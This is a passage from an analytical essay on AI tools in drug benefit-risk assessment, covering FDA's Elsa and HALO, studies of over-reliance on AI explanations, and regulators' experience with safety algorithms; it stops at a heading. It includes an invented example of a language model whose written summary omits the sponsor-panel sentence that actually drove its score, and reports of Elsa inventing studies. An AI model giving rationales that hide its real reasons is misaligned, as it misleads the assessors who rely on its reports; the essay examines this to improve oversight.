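An assessor reading a rationale can ask whether its sources support its claims, and whether its stated reasons actually led to the conclusion. The assessor can answer the first question by reading the sources. UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes checks of this kind on OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians. The researchers found misread research and a dangerously high drug dose. A pharmacist can catch both errors without knowing how the tool works.

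The second is much harder. Suppose a language model, not the additive formula, scores the basic example, and returns this invented summary:

> The new drug produced a response in 60% of patients, against 45% for the comparator. Serious harm was more common (6% against 3%) and patients tolerated the drug less well, but the gain in efficacy outweighs these drawbacks. The new drug's score is 0.64, against 0.60 for the comparator.

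Every figure in the summary is correct, and the assessor can find each one in the trial report. But the summary omits a sentence from the application reporting that a panel of specialists hired by the sponsor considered the balance favourable. Without that sentence in the application, the model would have scored the new drug at 0.57 and ranked the comparator higher.

Rereading would not reveal this. An assessor who could run the model might delete the sentence and have the model score the drug again several times, because a language model's output can vary between runs. The researchers in the hint experiments knew what to delete because they had added it, but an assessor with thousands of pages would have to guess. A regulator could routinely remove the obvious candidates, such as the company's name, the sponsor's own conclusions and earlier decisions by other regulators, to see whether the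 score changed.

An assessor can sensibly use a model's summary even if it doesn't give the model's real reasons, just as a judge can assess a lawyer's argument whether or not the lawyer believes it. The assessor can check the summary's facts and decide independently whether 15 more responses per 100 patients are worth 3 more cases of serious harm. But the assessor is then relying on the evidence and the argument, so the score of 0.64 adds nothing and shouldn't influence the decision.

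A safer design gives the language model less to do. Young describes a method in which a model translates a question into code and running the code produces the answer, so the steps shown are the ones that produced it. For a benefit-risk score, the model could extract the response and harm rates, and the additive formula could calculate the score from them. The panel's opinion could then affect the score only by changing one of the extracted figures, which the assessor can check against the trial report.

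### Elsa and HALO

Regulators have the same problem with their own tools. When the FDA launched Elsa, its in-house language model, in June 2025, it said staff could use the model to summarise adverse events to support safety assessments, compare drug labels and write code for databases. The agency was also using Elsa to speed up reviews of trial protocols and to choose sites for inspection.

Elsa 4.0 followed on 6 May 2026. The FDA says staff can now use it to build custom agents, generate documents, analyse numerical data, draw charts and search the web. The agency also merged more than 40 sources of data and applications into a platform called HALO (Harmonized AI & Lifecycle Operations for Data) and began connecting it to Elsa. Reviewers used to upload documents to Elsa themselves, but the connection lets them query the agency's data directly.

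No source shows Elsa producing benefit-risk scores. The FDA's announcements don't mention them, and neither do two outside accounts, *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, and *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026). Hogan Lovells reports that FDA officials told a 2026 conference that AI makes no regulatory decisions today, though they wouldn't rule it out for the future. The FDA (2026) now calls AI "Super Intelligence" on its web pages to follow an executive order on terminology, so the name doesn't mean the tools have new capabilities.

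Elsa could still affect a benefit-risk judgement through its summaries. Suppose it condenses 300 reports of side effects and leaves out four cases of liver failure. Every sentence in the summary might be true, but a reviewer who relied on it would understate the risk in the FDA's framework, and would notice the omission only by going back to the reports.

Athni says some people found that the first version of Elsa invented studies or misrepresented research, and that some reviewers called it "clunky". The FDA has since replaced Elsa's underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, with Google's Gemini. Hogan Lovells says it is unclear to what extent Elsa may still produce false citations. A reviewer can catch an invented study by trying to find it. Athni worries more that, with so much data on one platform, an error in one search could spread through the rest of a review.

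### Who checks the output

The FDA says that "human subject matter experts verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". Experts can check Elsa's sources and redo its arithmetic, but they can't verify how a language model selects what to put in a summary. The FDA doesn't explain in its announcement what verifying the "analytic processes" involves.

The FDA has been strict with a company that checked AI output too little. Its warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), which Drapeau discusses, went to a Michigan maker of homeopathic drugs on 2 April. The investigator found insects and filth in the plant, but the FDA also cited the poorly reviewed AI-written documents and "overreliance on artificial intelligence". The company had sold its drugs without first doing the process validation that the law requires. The owner said the company's AI agent had never mentioned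 the requirement. If production resumes, an authorised person in the company's quality unit must review and clear anything an AI agent produces.

The fault in the AI's documents was an omission, so checking them line by line would not have been enough. Only someone who already knew about process validation would have noticed it. FDA reviewers who use Elsa need the same kind of knowledge, and the agency has lost many experienced people. Athni reports that the US health department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and began rehiring some of them in May. The FDA still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Fierce Biotech's *FDA says it's hiring more than 1,000 new staffers* quotes the agency as saying it is filling 1,050 positions, including reviewers.

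These figures cover the whole agency, so they don't show how many of the people lost could have checked Elsa's work on a medicine. AI use has grown over the same period. According to Bilodeau, the number of AI uses the FDA reported rose by 148% between 2024 and 2025. Hogan Lovells reports the health secretary's claim that more than 90% of FDA reviewers now use AI tools. Athni also warns that reviewers who let AI do the synthesis may gradually lose the skill to spot its errors. New staff could be at greater risk because they might never develop that skill.

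The agency's leadership has changed too. It has lost its chief AI officer, its acting chief information officer and Marty Makary, the commissioner who launched Elsa and resigned in May 2026. In November the White House withdrew its nominee for commissioner, Heidi Overton, according to Scripps News' *White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton after wavering support from Senate* (2026). The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, who had called AI a top priority, then resigned, effective 4 December. Bascom and Cooper (2026) report in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* that Sara Brenner is the next acting commissioner. Different officials are now responsible for keeping the promise that experts would verify everything Elsa does.

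## Whether explanations improve decisions or only increase agreement

The FDA relies on human experts to catch its AI tools' mistakes. Explanations could help them do that, but could also make them more likely to accept any output, right or wrong. Researchers can tell these effects apart only by separately measuring how often people accept right and wrong outputs.

### Agreement, accuracy and caught errors

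Suppose a model sorts 100 reports of side effects into serious and non-serious, and gets 85 right. An assessor sees each answer and either accepts it or gives the opposite one, so rejecting an answer corrects it if it was wrong and creates a mistake if it was right. The figures below are invented, and explanations A and B are two ways of explaining the same answers.

| | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
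|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 85) | 75 | 82 | 82 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 15) | 9 | 12 | 6 |
| Agreement with the model | 84% | 94% | 88% |
| Accuracy of the final answers | 81% | 85% | 91% |
| Model errors caught | 40% | 20% | 60% |

Explanation A raises both agreement and accuracy, but the assessor now catches only 3 of the model's 15 errors, down from 6. Accuracy rises only because the assessor wrongly overrules the model 3 times instead of 10. With the explanation, the assessor gets 85 right, which is no better than the model alone.

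With explanation A, over-reliance (the share of wrong outputs the assessor accepts) rises from 60% to 80%, while under-reliance (the share of right outputs the assessor rejects) falls from 12% to 4%. Warranted trust requires a wide gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong outputs. That gap is 28 points without an explanation (88% versus 60%), 16 points with explanation A, and 56 points with explanation B.

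Explanation A mostly just makes the assessor accept more outputs. The assessor accepts 10 more, and 7 of them are right. Picking 10 at random from the 16 the assessor used to reject would have given about 6 right ones. Explanation B also raises agreement, so a rise in agreement isn't a bad sign in itself.

The kind of mistake that remains also matters. With explanation A, the final answers contain 4 fewer mistakes in total but 3 more that come from the model. The model's mistakes recur whenever similar reports come in, whereas an assessor's own mistakes tend to be scattered. A second assessor who uses the same model and explanation may well accept the same model mistakes.

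### Studies of stated trust

Much of the recent research measures how far people say they trust a system. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) gave eight professional sleep scorers an AI system that marks arousals (brief disruptions of sleep) in overnight recordings. In some phases the scorers saw only the marks, while in others they also saw feature attributions for each mark, the system's confidence, and the threshold it used. On a ten-point scale, they rated their trust at 7.3 without this information and 8.8 with it. They rated their confidence in their own manual scoring at 8.4, so on average they trusted the system with explanations slightly more than their own scoring.

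At least one of these scorers, HU-5, trusted the system too much. HU-5 said the system had marked 95% of arousals correctly, but on the two recordings that everyone scored first alone and then with the system's help, only 62% of its marks matched the hospital's reference scoring. With that help, HU-5 marked 311 arousals, while the reference scoring had 160.

A chart of the model's overall behaviour also gave reason for caution, because it ranked breathing movements and pulse as the most important signals, although the scoring guidelines require an arousal to be visible in the brain's electrical activity. One scorer noticed that the system used very different data from a human scorer, and another suggested giving brain signals more weight. The group still rated the explanations 8.5 out of 10 for plausibility. The odd ranking may reflect a real pattern in the body or come from the attribution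 method, since Kraft and colleagues used random noise as the baseline and accepted that some explanations might be unfaithful.

Explanations written by a language model have a similar effect on stated trust. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 online participants seven visual explanations, including SHAP and LIME charts, both with and without a written interpretation by GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, the text raised participants' self-rated understanding of the model being explained from 3.61 to 3.96, and their trust in its prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. An earlier run with 63 other people and the older GPT-4o gave similar gains.

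Participants made no decisions in this study, so it can't show whether they came to trust correct predictions more than incorrect ones. It also didn't test their understanding. Nearly all of the rise in trust went along with a rise in how well participants felt they understood, but both were self-reported, and a generally good impression of the text could have raised both.

The texts may also have worked partly as advertising. The researchers prompted GPT-5.6 Sol to include any relevant improvements in accuracy, so the text about a circuit-board inspection system reported that heat maps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. A reader could reasonably trust the system more after learning this, without understanding the heat map any better. Participants spent only about 5% longer on pages with a text, a difference that could be due to chance, so many may have skimmed it.

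Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; but Explanations Do*, measured performance as well as trust. Their 213 online participants adjusted the settings of a virtual machine to cook a perfect soft-boiled egg, starting from settings that an optimisation program recommended. They succeeded with 29% of the eggs without explanations and 54% with them. Their total score on a trust questionnaire rose only from 58.6 to 61.2. The format of the explanation (a chart, a list of rules or a sentence) made no significant difference.

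This is a large improvement in an objective result, but it may not have come from an explanation in the usual sense. For an ostrich egg, the program recommended a yolk-to-white ratio of 0.8, an egg temperature of 32°C and a yolk temperature of 63°C. The right values were 0.7, 34°C and 62°C. The explanation advised a ratio between 0.6 and 0.7, an egg temperature between 32°C and 34°C and a yolk temperature between 61°C and 62°C. This gave participants new information that contained the answer, and two of the three ranges ruled out the program's recommendation. Everyone also did the tasks without explanations first, so practice may account for part of the gain. The study didn't measure over-reliance.

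*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) found that people reported the most trust when explanations of loan decisions were interactive, but it had only 15 participants, spread across four kinds of explanation.

Stated trust can also differ from behaviour. Kraft and colleagues cite work by Gaube and colleagues (2021) on clinicians who say they are sceptical of AI advice but rely on it anyway.

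### What health researchers measure

Studies of AI explanations measure trust more often than performance. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, examined 82 studies in which people used or judged explanations from a working AI system. About 30 of the studies measured trust, and 23 measured how well people did the task. Understanding was measured most often, in 33 studies, but 17 of those relied only on what people said they understood.

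Only two studies in the review covered reliance, defined as willingness to hand control to the machine, which is different from over-reliance. Ten studies came closer to measuring over-reliance by recording how often people agreed with the system or changed their minds after seeing an explanation. The review classes this as "explanation power", an explanation's capacity to make the user accept a prediction. Explanation A in the invented example would count as powerful by that measure.

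None of this research concerns benefit-risk scores. The three pharmacology studies in the review are about finding new uses for existing drugs or judging whether a drug suits a disease.

Many of the studies are also too small to measure over-reliance. Of the 41 purely quantitative ones, 21 had 16 participants or fewer. Good models rarely make errors, so a study needs many cases to include enough of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 20% in the share of errors caught, researchers would need people to judge about 80 wrong outputs with explanations and another 80 without. If the model is right 85% of the time, that means more than 500 cases in each condition, even if every judgement is independent. Adding errors reduces the number of cases needed, but it may make people more watchful than they would be at work.

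### Explanations of wrong outputs

In 2021, two groups published experiments that measured decisions instead of ratings. Bansal and colleagues chose tasks, such as judging whether a review was positive, at which people and the model were about equally accurate. People working with the model did better than either alone, but explanations did not improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Bansal and colleagues pointed out that the earlier studies in which explanations had helped used models more accurate than people. With such a model, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise accuracy, as explanation A does.

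Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked participants to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear formula, and showed some of them its weights. Those who saw a formula with only two inputs were better at predicting its output. But people who could see the weights were worse at noticing when the formula was badly wrong about an unusual apartment. The researchers thought the extra detail might have overloaded them. An assessor reading an MCDA table of weights and values could similarly check the sum and miss an absurd input. However, estimating a price in an online experiment is a much more casual task than assessing a medicine, and participants had no colleagues or sponsor to point out what they had missed.

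In the most relevant experiment with health professionals, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from descriptions of real cases. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The clinicians saw a standard model's output for some cases and a deliberately biased model's output for others. One biased model, for example, favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the chest X-ray, which for the biased models highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis.

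Working alone, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

| | Output only | Output and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models did much more harm than the standard model did good, and the heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, which wasn't statistically significant. Their true effect could plausibly be anything from a further loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 7. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that the heat maps were useless, but even a 7-point gain would not have made up the loss.

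These results suggest that assessors might not reject an absurd model, such as one that scored medicines by company size, even when a faithful explanation exposed it. The clinicians were in a similar position, and most of the damage remained after they saw the explanations. Assessors would probably do better, because a bar labelled "company size" is easier to read than a heat map, at least when the name of the bad input makes the problem obvious.

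A wrong explanation can do harm even when the output is right. Truss and colleagues cite experiments in which people who received correct advice with incorrect explanations picked up the flawed reasoning and kept using it after they stopped working with the AI. An assessor who concluded from a misleading chart that tolerability hardly matters could carry that belief into the next assessment, done without a model.

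### Confidence scores in breast cancer diagnosis

Confidence scores should be a simple way to match people's trust to a model's reliability, because they show which predictions are uncertain. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 28 US clinicians classify ultrasound images of breast tissue as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians worked alone in the first round, then received suggestions from an AI system that was about 81% accurate. Later rounds added the probability of each diagnosis, then the location of the suspected tumour, then areas of high and low confidence within the image.

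When the system's confidence was below 90%, clinicians trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer than when they saw no confidence figure, which is how people should respond to a warning. When confidence was 90% or higher, trust rose by 0.10 points on the rating scale, which could easily be chance, yet the paper's summary says that high confidence "substantially increased trust".

The study also reports that high confidence scores led clinicians to over-rely on the system and made their diagnoses less accurate, but the evidence for this is weak. Accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower with high scores and 8.7 points lower with low scores, yet the study reports only the first difference as statistically significant. Those results are hard to reconcile unless the second estimate was far less precise.

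Rezaeian and colleagues inferred over-reliance from the fall in accuracy and didn't count how many wrong suggestions the clinicians accepted. Each clinician saw only ten images in a round, and the system would have got about two of them wrong. The confidence scores also came with particular images instead of being assigned at random, so some of the differences may reflect how hard the images were. Every clinician went through the rounds in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have affected the later ones.

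The researchers tested only how the more detailed explanations affected mental demand and stress, not trust or accuracy. Mental demand didn't change significantly, but stress rose when the system began to show the tumour's location. Their earlier study found that different levels of explanation made no difference to trust. They also cite work by Ahn and colleagues in which SHAP and LIME didn't significantly improve trust or performance, and feedback on results mattered more. A clinician can often get such feedback from a biopsy, but an assessor gets none on whether a benefit-risk score was right.

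### People who do worse than the model alone

Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were mainly in decision tasks. Where people were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both, but where the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to how well the combination did.

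The sleep study fits this pattern. Kraft and colleagues used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of marks that are right with the share of arousals found. The scorers averaged 0.42 alone and 0.56 with the AI, while the AI alone reached 0.70. Researchers who compared only the first two figures would conclude that the scorers and the AI worked well together, but a hospital that saw all three might question whether the scorers added anything.

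But the reference for these figures was the hospital's routine scoring, in which a single expert had marked each recording, and the AI had learned from the same hospital's data. The scorers in the study hardly agreed with one another about what counted as an arousal, reaching about 0.1 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI's advantage may therefore come partly from having learned the hospital's scoring habits, much as a model trained on past approvals learns a regulator's habits.

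The study is also the strongest recent claim that explanations improve experts' decisions. The team reports that when scorers worked alone first and then used the AI to check their work, explanations improved their performance by about 30%. The figure comes from dividing the scorers' F1 by the AI's own F1 on the same recording:

| When the AI's marks appeared | Explanations | Scorers with AI | AI alone | Ratio |
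|---|---|---|---|---|
| After manual scoring | Yes | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| After manual scoring | No | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| From the start | Yes | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| From the start | No | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Each row comes from a different recording, and the AI happened to do worse on the two that came with explanations. This raises the ratio of the scorers' F1 to the AI's even if the scorers do no better. The scorers' own F1 was 13% higher with explanations when the AI came second, and 7% lower when it was available from the start. Over both arrangements, it was 0.57 with explanations and 0.55 without. Dividing by the AI's score assumes that a recording that is hard for the AI is equally hard for people, which a study with one recording per condition can't establish.

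A regulator can't use the meta-analysis to predict whether its assessors would make a model's benefit-risk scores better or worse, because it has no correct scores to show whether the assessors or the model is more accurate. It could compare their accuracy on the factual parts, such as extracted harm rates.

### When checking is cheaper than redoing the work

Some experiments do find that explanations help people catch errors. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue that this depends on how people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, and that those who accept a model's mistakes aren't simply careless or overawed. In their account, many explanations take almost as much effort to check as doing the task again.

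Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether explanations make people less likely to accept an AI's wrong answers. In five experiments, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with an AI's help. In an easy maze, explanations made little difference, because people could find the exit themselves about as quickly as they could study an explanation. In a hard maze, tracing a route that the AI had highlighted was much quicker than solving the maze, and people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the reward for a right answer was larger.

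In this invented example, an AI tool summarises a drug's safety data and makes an important error in 15% of cases. Redoing the summary takes 40 minutes and catches every error. Checking it with the help of an explanation takes 10 minutes and catches 80% of errors. The last two columns give the average total per case in minutes, which is the time spent plus a penalty for any undetected error. The penalty is the time an assessor would spend to avoid one such error, set at 200 minutes in one column and 2,000 in the other.

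| Choice | Minutes spent | Errors missed per 100 cases | Cost if an error is worth 200 minutes | Cost if an error is worth 2,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 15 | 30 | 300 |
| Check with the explanation | 10 | 3 | 16 | 70 |
| Redo | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Without the explanation, an assessor who considers an error as bad as losing 200 minutes would accept the summary, because redoing it would take 40 minutes and accepting it would lose only 30 on average. The explanation makes checking the best choice, so over-reliance falls. If checking took 35 minutes, or took 10 minutes but caught only one error in ten, accepting would again be the best choice and the assessor would have no reason to use the explanation.

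When an error is as bad as losing 2,000 minutes, redoing the work is the best choice, and an explanation that catches 80% of errors isn't good enough to replace it. For the public, a missed sign of liver failure may well belong in this column. But an assessor with a deadline loses the 40 minutes and bears little of the harm from the error, so may act as if it belonged in the other column. A better explanation won't remove that conflict, but more time or a rule requiring a second look might.

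The strongest contrary result fits this account. Truss and colleagues cite experiments by Senoner and colleagues in which heat maps improved experts' performance at inspecting products and reading medical images. In the factory task, the heat map showed inspectors which part of a circuit board looked abnormal, so they only had to examine that part of the real board, where a missing component is plain to see. Their defect detection rate rose to 93% with no loss of speed. The egg study is similar, because participants learned after every attempt whether the egg was undercooked or overcooked and could easily test any advice.

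Written reasoning can also help if people can compare it with the evidence. In a radiology experiment that Truss and colleagues describe, a language model's step-by-step reasoning led to more accurate diagnoses than its standard output did. A radiologist can check the scan for a finding named in the reasoning, even if the model did not use that finding.

The sleep scorers took longer with explanations than without them. The median time was 66 minutes rather than 38 when the AI came after manual scoring, and 36 minutes rather than 18 when it was there from the start. Some of the difference arose because the team had asked the scorers to engage with the explanations, and the scorers got faster as they became used to them. Yet they rated the explained marks as easier to check, at 8.8 out of 10 against 7.8. One scorer said that explanations had made the work much faster, but had taken about twice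 as long with them in one of the two arrangements. A regulator would need to time its assessors to find out whether explanations saved them effort.

If the account is right, explanations should be more useful for harder cases, because redoing the work takes more effort. Of the health studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed, two found that people thought explanations more useful for harder cases, and one found the opposite. Experience may also matter. Kraft and colleagues cite research by Gaube and colleagues (2023) in which less experienced clinicians gained most from explanations and experts did not gain significantly, perhaps because experts can judge a case about as quickly as they can read the explanation.

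The time it takes to check a benefit-risk score varies greatly with the kind of explanation. With a page reference, an assessor can check a harm rate of 6% in a minute, while finding the figure in a long trial report without one could take an hour. Recalculating an additive score from its table of weights and values takes a few minutes. A SHAP chart that gives serious harm −0.14 can't be checked against the trial report, because the figure describes the model. An assessor who couldn't run the model would have to accept the chart unchecked or assess the medicine from the beginning.

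### Deciding before seeing the output

The other promising approach is to change when people see the AI's output. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to choose a healthier substitute for an ingredient in a meal. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation straight away. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion, or ask for it. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs, called cognitive forcing, than with explanations alone, though some over-reliance remained. They gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most. The benefit was also greater for people who said they enjoyed demanding thought, so these designs may be least effective for the people who most need help.

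Kraft and colleagues also found that people preferred the less accurate way of using the AI. When scorers had the AI's marks from the start, they counted too few arousals, 43% fewer than the reference in the version without explanations. When they scored the recording alone and then used the AI to check their work, their counts were about 24 percentage points closer to the reference on average. Explanations had no significant effect on the counts. Six of the eight scorers still preferred to have the AI from the start, which took about half as long. One of them called it "somewhat tempting for newcomers".

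The results are less clear for individual arousals. The timing made no significant difference, and the recordings again differed between conditions. HU-5's behaviour also complicates the results. In a phase with marks from the start and no explanations, this scorer reviewed only the places the AI had marked, accepted nearly all the marks, and came closer to the correct count than anyone else. This worked because the AI did well on that recording. If the AI had missed many arousals, HU-5 would have missed them too, with no way of noticing.

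Deciding before seeing the score would add less work for a medicines regulator than it did for the sleep scorers, because assessors already write up their own view of the benefits and risks. If they opened a sponsor's score only after that, they would have extra work only when it differed from their view. An assessor who preferred the comparator and then found that the score favoured the new drug would have a specific difference to investigate, such as the weight given to serious harm.

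Having assessors decide before they see the tool's answer also carries a risk, because people who have committed to an answer may defend it even when the tool is right. In the invented example, assessors would then reject more than 10 correct outputs. A regulator could test for this with extracted harm rates, which can be checked against the trial reports. It would give assessors a mixture of correct figures and planted misreadings, have some decide before seeing the tool's answer and others after, and count both the errors they caught and the correct figures they rejected.

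## What regulators' staff have accepted and rejected

FDA staff have accepted an algorithm that finds duplicate reports of side effects and resisted one that judges whether the drug caused the harm. The agency developed both for its safety reviewers, who read such reports about medicines already on sale. Neither algorithm produces a benefit-risk score, but judging causality is similar to judging benefit and risk because reviewers weigh many facts and can't check their conclusion against a known answer.

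*Trust but Verify* (Ball, Talal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the reviewers responded to each tool. Three of its five authors work in the FDA office that monitors drug safety, so they know the tools well but have a stake in them. The paper reports the agency's experience rather than a controlled comparison.

### The duplicate finder

A patient, a doctor and a drug company may all report the same case of liver failure, and a reviewer who counted it three times would overstate the risk. The share of duplicate reports varies greatly from drug to drug, and ranged from 0 to 94% in the reviews covered by *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics*.

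Reviewers used to search for duplicate reports with spreadsheets, comparing the standard fields of two reports first and then the written accounts. The algorithm compares many of the same details. Its developers showed reviewers how its features corresponded to the details they already compared, and which features had led it to match two reports. In a six-month study, reviewers tried it on their own cases. Most said they were likely or very likely to use it and had medium to high confidence in its output, and one called it "a good second check".

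Regulators' staff accepted the deduplication algorithm even though it made many mistakes. *Increased Confidence in Deduplication of Drug Safety Reports with Natural Language Processing* (Kreimeyer, Dang and colleagues, 2022) compared it with reviewers' own decisions on 27 sets of reports. On average, it found 71% of the pairs that reviewers considered duplicates, and 67% of the pairs it flagged were duplicates. At those rates, in a set with 100 duplicate pairs, it would find 71 and wrongly flag about 35 others.

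A reviewer can dismiss the 35 false matches by comparing the two reports in each. The 29 missed pairs are a bigger problem because they don't appear on the list. Reviewers would still find some of them if they kept searching for duplicates themselves, but not if they trusted the tool enough to stop. The FDA now runs the algorithm on all past and incoming reports, according to *Artificial Intelligence-based Deduplication Algorithm for Classification of Duplicate Reports*, an entry in the US health department's list of its AI uses.

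### The causality algorithm

To judge whether a drug caused a reaction, a reviewer considers when the reaction began, whether it stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug, what other drugs the patient took, and whether the patient's illness could explain the reaction. The FDA trained a model on reports that experts had rated on a five-point scale, from "certain" to "unassessable".

The experts often disagreed. After the researchers merged the five ratings into two groups (at least possible, or not), all three experts still agreed on only 61% of reports. On each of the other reports, two of the three agreed, so any two experts agreed on about 74% of reports on average (61% plus a third of 39%). Some of that agreement could be chance. If each expert had sorted the reports at random, with an 80% chance of putting each one in the same group, all three would still have agreed on 52%.

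A model that agreed with one expert 74% of the time would therefore do as well as a typical colleague. But even with an explanation of the model's reasoning, a reviewer who disagreed with it would have no simple way to tell whether they or the model was wrong.

The FDA's developers suggested two ways to use the model. Reviewers could read the reports with the highest predicted likelihood of causation first, but they would still have to assess every report. Or the model could set aside reports with too little information to assess, but reviewers feared that it would discard an important case. The reviewers asked to see the components of the algorithm, not just its final classification. They also thought the model's performance was inadequate, and objected that it couldn't use medical knowledge from outside the report.

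### Explanation or ease of checking

Ball and colleagues explain the difference by saying that the duplicate finder followed steps close to the reviewers' own, its output was easier to check, and its mistakes mattered less. They base this account on Diffusion of Innovations, a theory of how new technologies spread. But they applied the theory after they knew which tool reviewers preferred, and the tools differed in all these ways at once, so the account can't show how much each reason mattered.

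Explanation probably played some part. Reviewers could see why the duplicate finder had matched two reports, and they complained that the causality model didn't explain enough. But they also objected that the causality model used features human reviewers don't use. A fuller explanation might have shown them more such features and made them like the model less. That would be good if the features were irrelevant, but bad if the model had found a useful pattern that people had missed.

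Ease of checking probably mattered more, because reviewers tolerated an algorithm that was wrong about a third of the pairs it flagged. The typical set in the 2022 study had 281 reports, which can form 39,340 pairs. The algorithm reduces these to a short list, and each pair on it takes little work to check. To check a causality verdict, the reviewer has to redo the whole assessment, weighing the timing, the other drugs and the medical history again. This fits the argument of Vasconcelos and colleagues that people check a model's output when checking takes much less work than redoing the task.

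To test whether reviewers accepted the duplicate finder because it displays the matching features, the FDA could hide those features from half of them. If that half accepted the tool just as readily, the display was not the reason. The comparison suggests that assessors would more readily accept a benefit-risk tool that extracts harm rates with page references than one that returns a score of 0.64 with a chart.

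### Five field tests in Europe

Between October 2010 and February 2011, staff at the national medicines agencies of France, the UK, the Netherlands, Germany and Spain built benefit-risk scores themselves. The EMA had asked each agency to choose a drug it was reviewing. Four to six assessors and experts then spent a day with facilitators building an MCDA model, while the official assessment continued separately.

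Participants answered 20 questions on a seven-point scale at the start and end of the day. The first time, they rated their agency's usual process, and the second time, the modelling session. Nineteen people completed both questionnaires. The session scored higher on every question, by 1.12 points on average. Some of the largest differences were:

| What the process helps people do | Average difference |
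|---|---|
| Test how different perspectives affect the result | +2.95 |
| Explore how more or less uncertainty affects the balance | +2.47 |
| See the impact of uncertainties | +1.84 |
| Make assumptions and trade-offs explicit | +1.37 |

The participants most valued being able to change something and see what happened, which a printed attribution chart doesn't allow.

One of the five drugs was for a rare disease, and its only trial had very few patients. The drug at first had a large lead over the placebo. The group then entered the pessimistic end of the range for each benefit and for the infection rate, and the lead fell to 5 points out of 100. A change of less than 5 points in the weight on infections could then put the placebo ahead.

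The participants also preferred the chart that showed the weighted difference between the drug and a comparator on each effect to the other charts. For the new drug in the running example, these differences would be +0.15, −0.09 and −0.02. This is direct evidence that regulators' staff like a display that looks just like a feature attribution. But they had set the weights themselves, and the model was a simple sum, so the chart left nothing out. Their preference doesn't show that they should trust a similar chart for a neural network.

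The assessors had more difficulty comparing very different effects. The drugs were confidential, so the EMA illustrates the method with a hypothetical arthritis drug, Drug X. In that example, the assessors struggled to weigh deaths against the best level of response, then gave the two equal weight. The scale ran from 0 to 100% of patients for response and from 0 to 3% for deaths, so equal weight made avoiding 3 deaths worth 100 responses, or about 33 responses per death. An assessor who saw the judgement put this way might well want to revise it, and could do so because the weights are visible.

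The questionnaire results are encouraging but weak evidence for scoring. The agencies chose drugs they thought suited the method, and the people who ran the workshops also wrote the report. No comparison group spent a day in structured discussion without numbers, so much of the favourable response might be due to the facilitator. The questionnaires measured what people thought of the process, not whether they made better judgements.

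### High, medium and low in South Africa

South Africa's medicines regulator tried a structured assessment without a total score or any AI. In *The value of a structured, systematic approach to benefit-risk assessment of medicines* (Danks, Semete-Makokotlela and colleagues, 2025), three assessors used a template called UMBRA (Universal Methodology for Benefit-Risk Assessment). They listed a drug's benefits and risks, rated the importance of each as high, medium or low, commented on the uncertainties, and wrote a conclusion. Each assessor did this for one drug the regulator had already reviewed and one new application.

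The assessors liked the template but said it could only add to their usual written assessment, not replace it. One admitted concentrating on "a few selected efficacy endpoints" and on serious side effects. Using the template made this assessor also consider moderate side effects that affect many patients. This benefit is modest but practical, and it doesn't depend on a formula.

Even with the ratings, the assessor still had to do the hardest step, weighing the benefits against the risks. For brexpiprazole, a schizophrenia drug, the assessor rated both the main benefit and the risks as high, then judged the balance positive. The ratings show what the assessor thought was important, but not how much risk they would accept for that benefit. Numerical weights would have required the assessor to specify that trade-off.

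For five of the six drugs, the assessors reached the same conclusion as the EMA. For the sixth, the cancer drug cabozantinib, the assessor wanted more information first. The template includes a section on other regulators' decisions, which the assessors filled in before reaching their own, so this agreement isn't good evidence that the template works. Only one assessor used the template for each drug, so the study can't show whether it makes assessors more consistent with one another. Walker, one of the template's creators, co-wrote the study.

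### SHAP in a company's safety department

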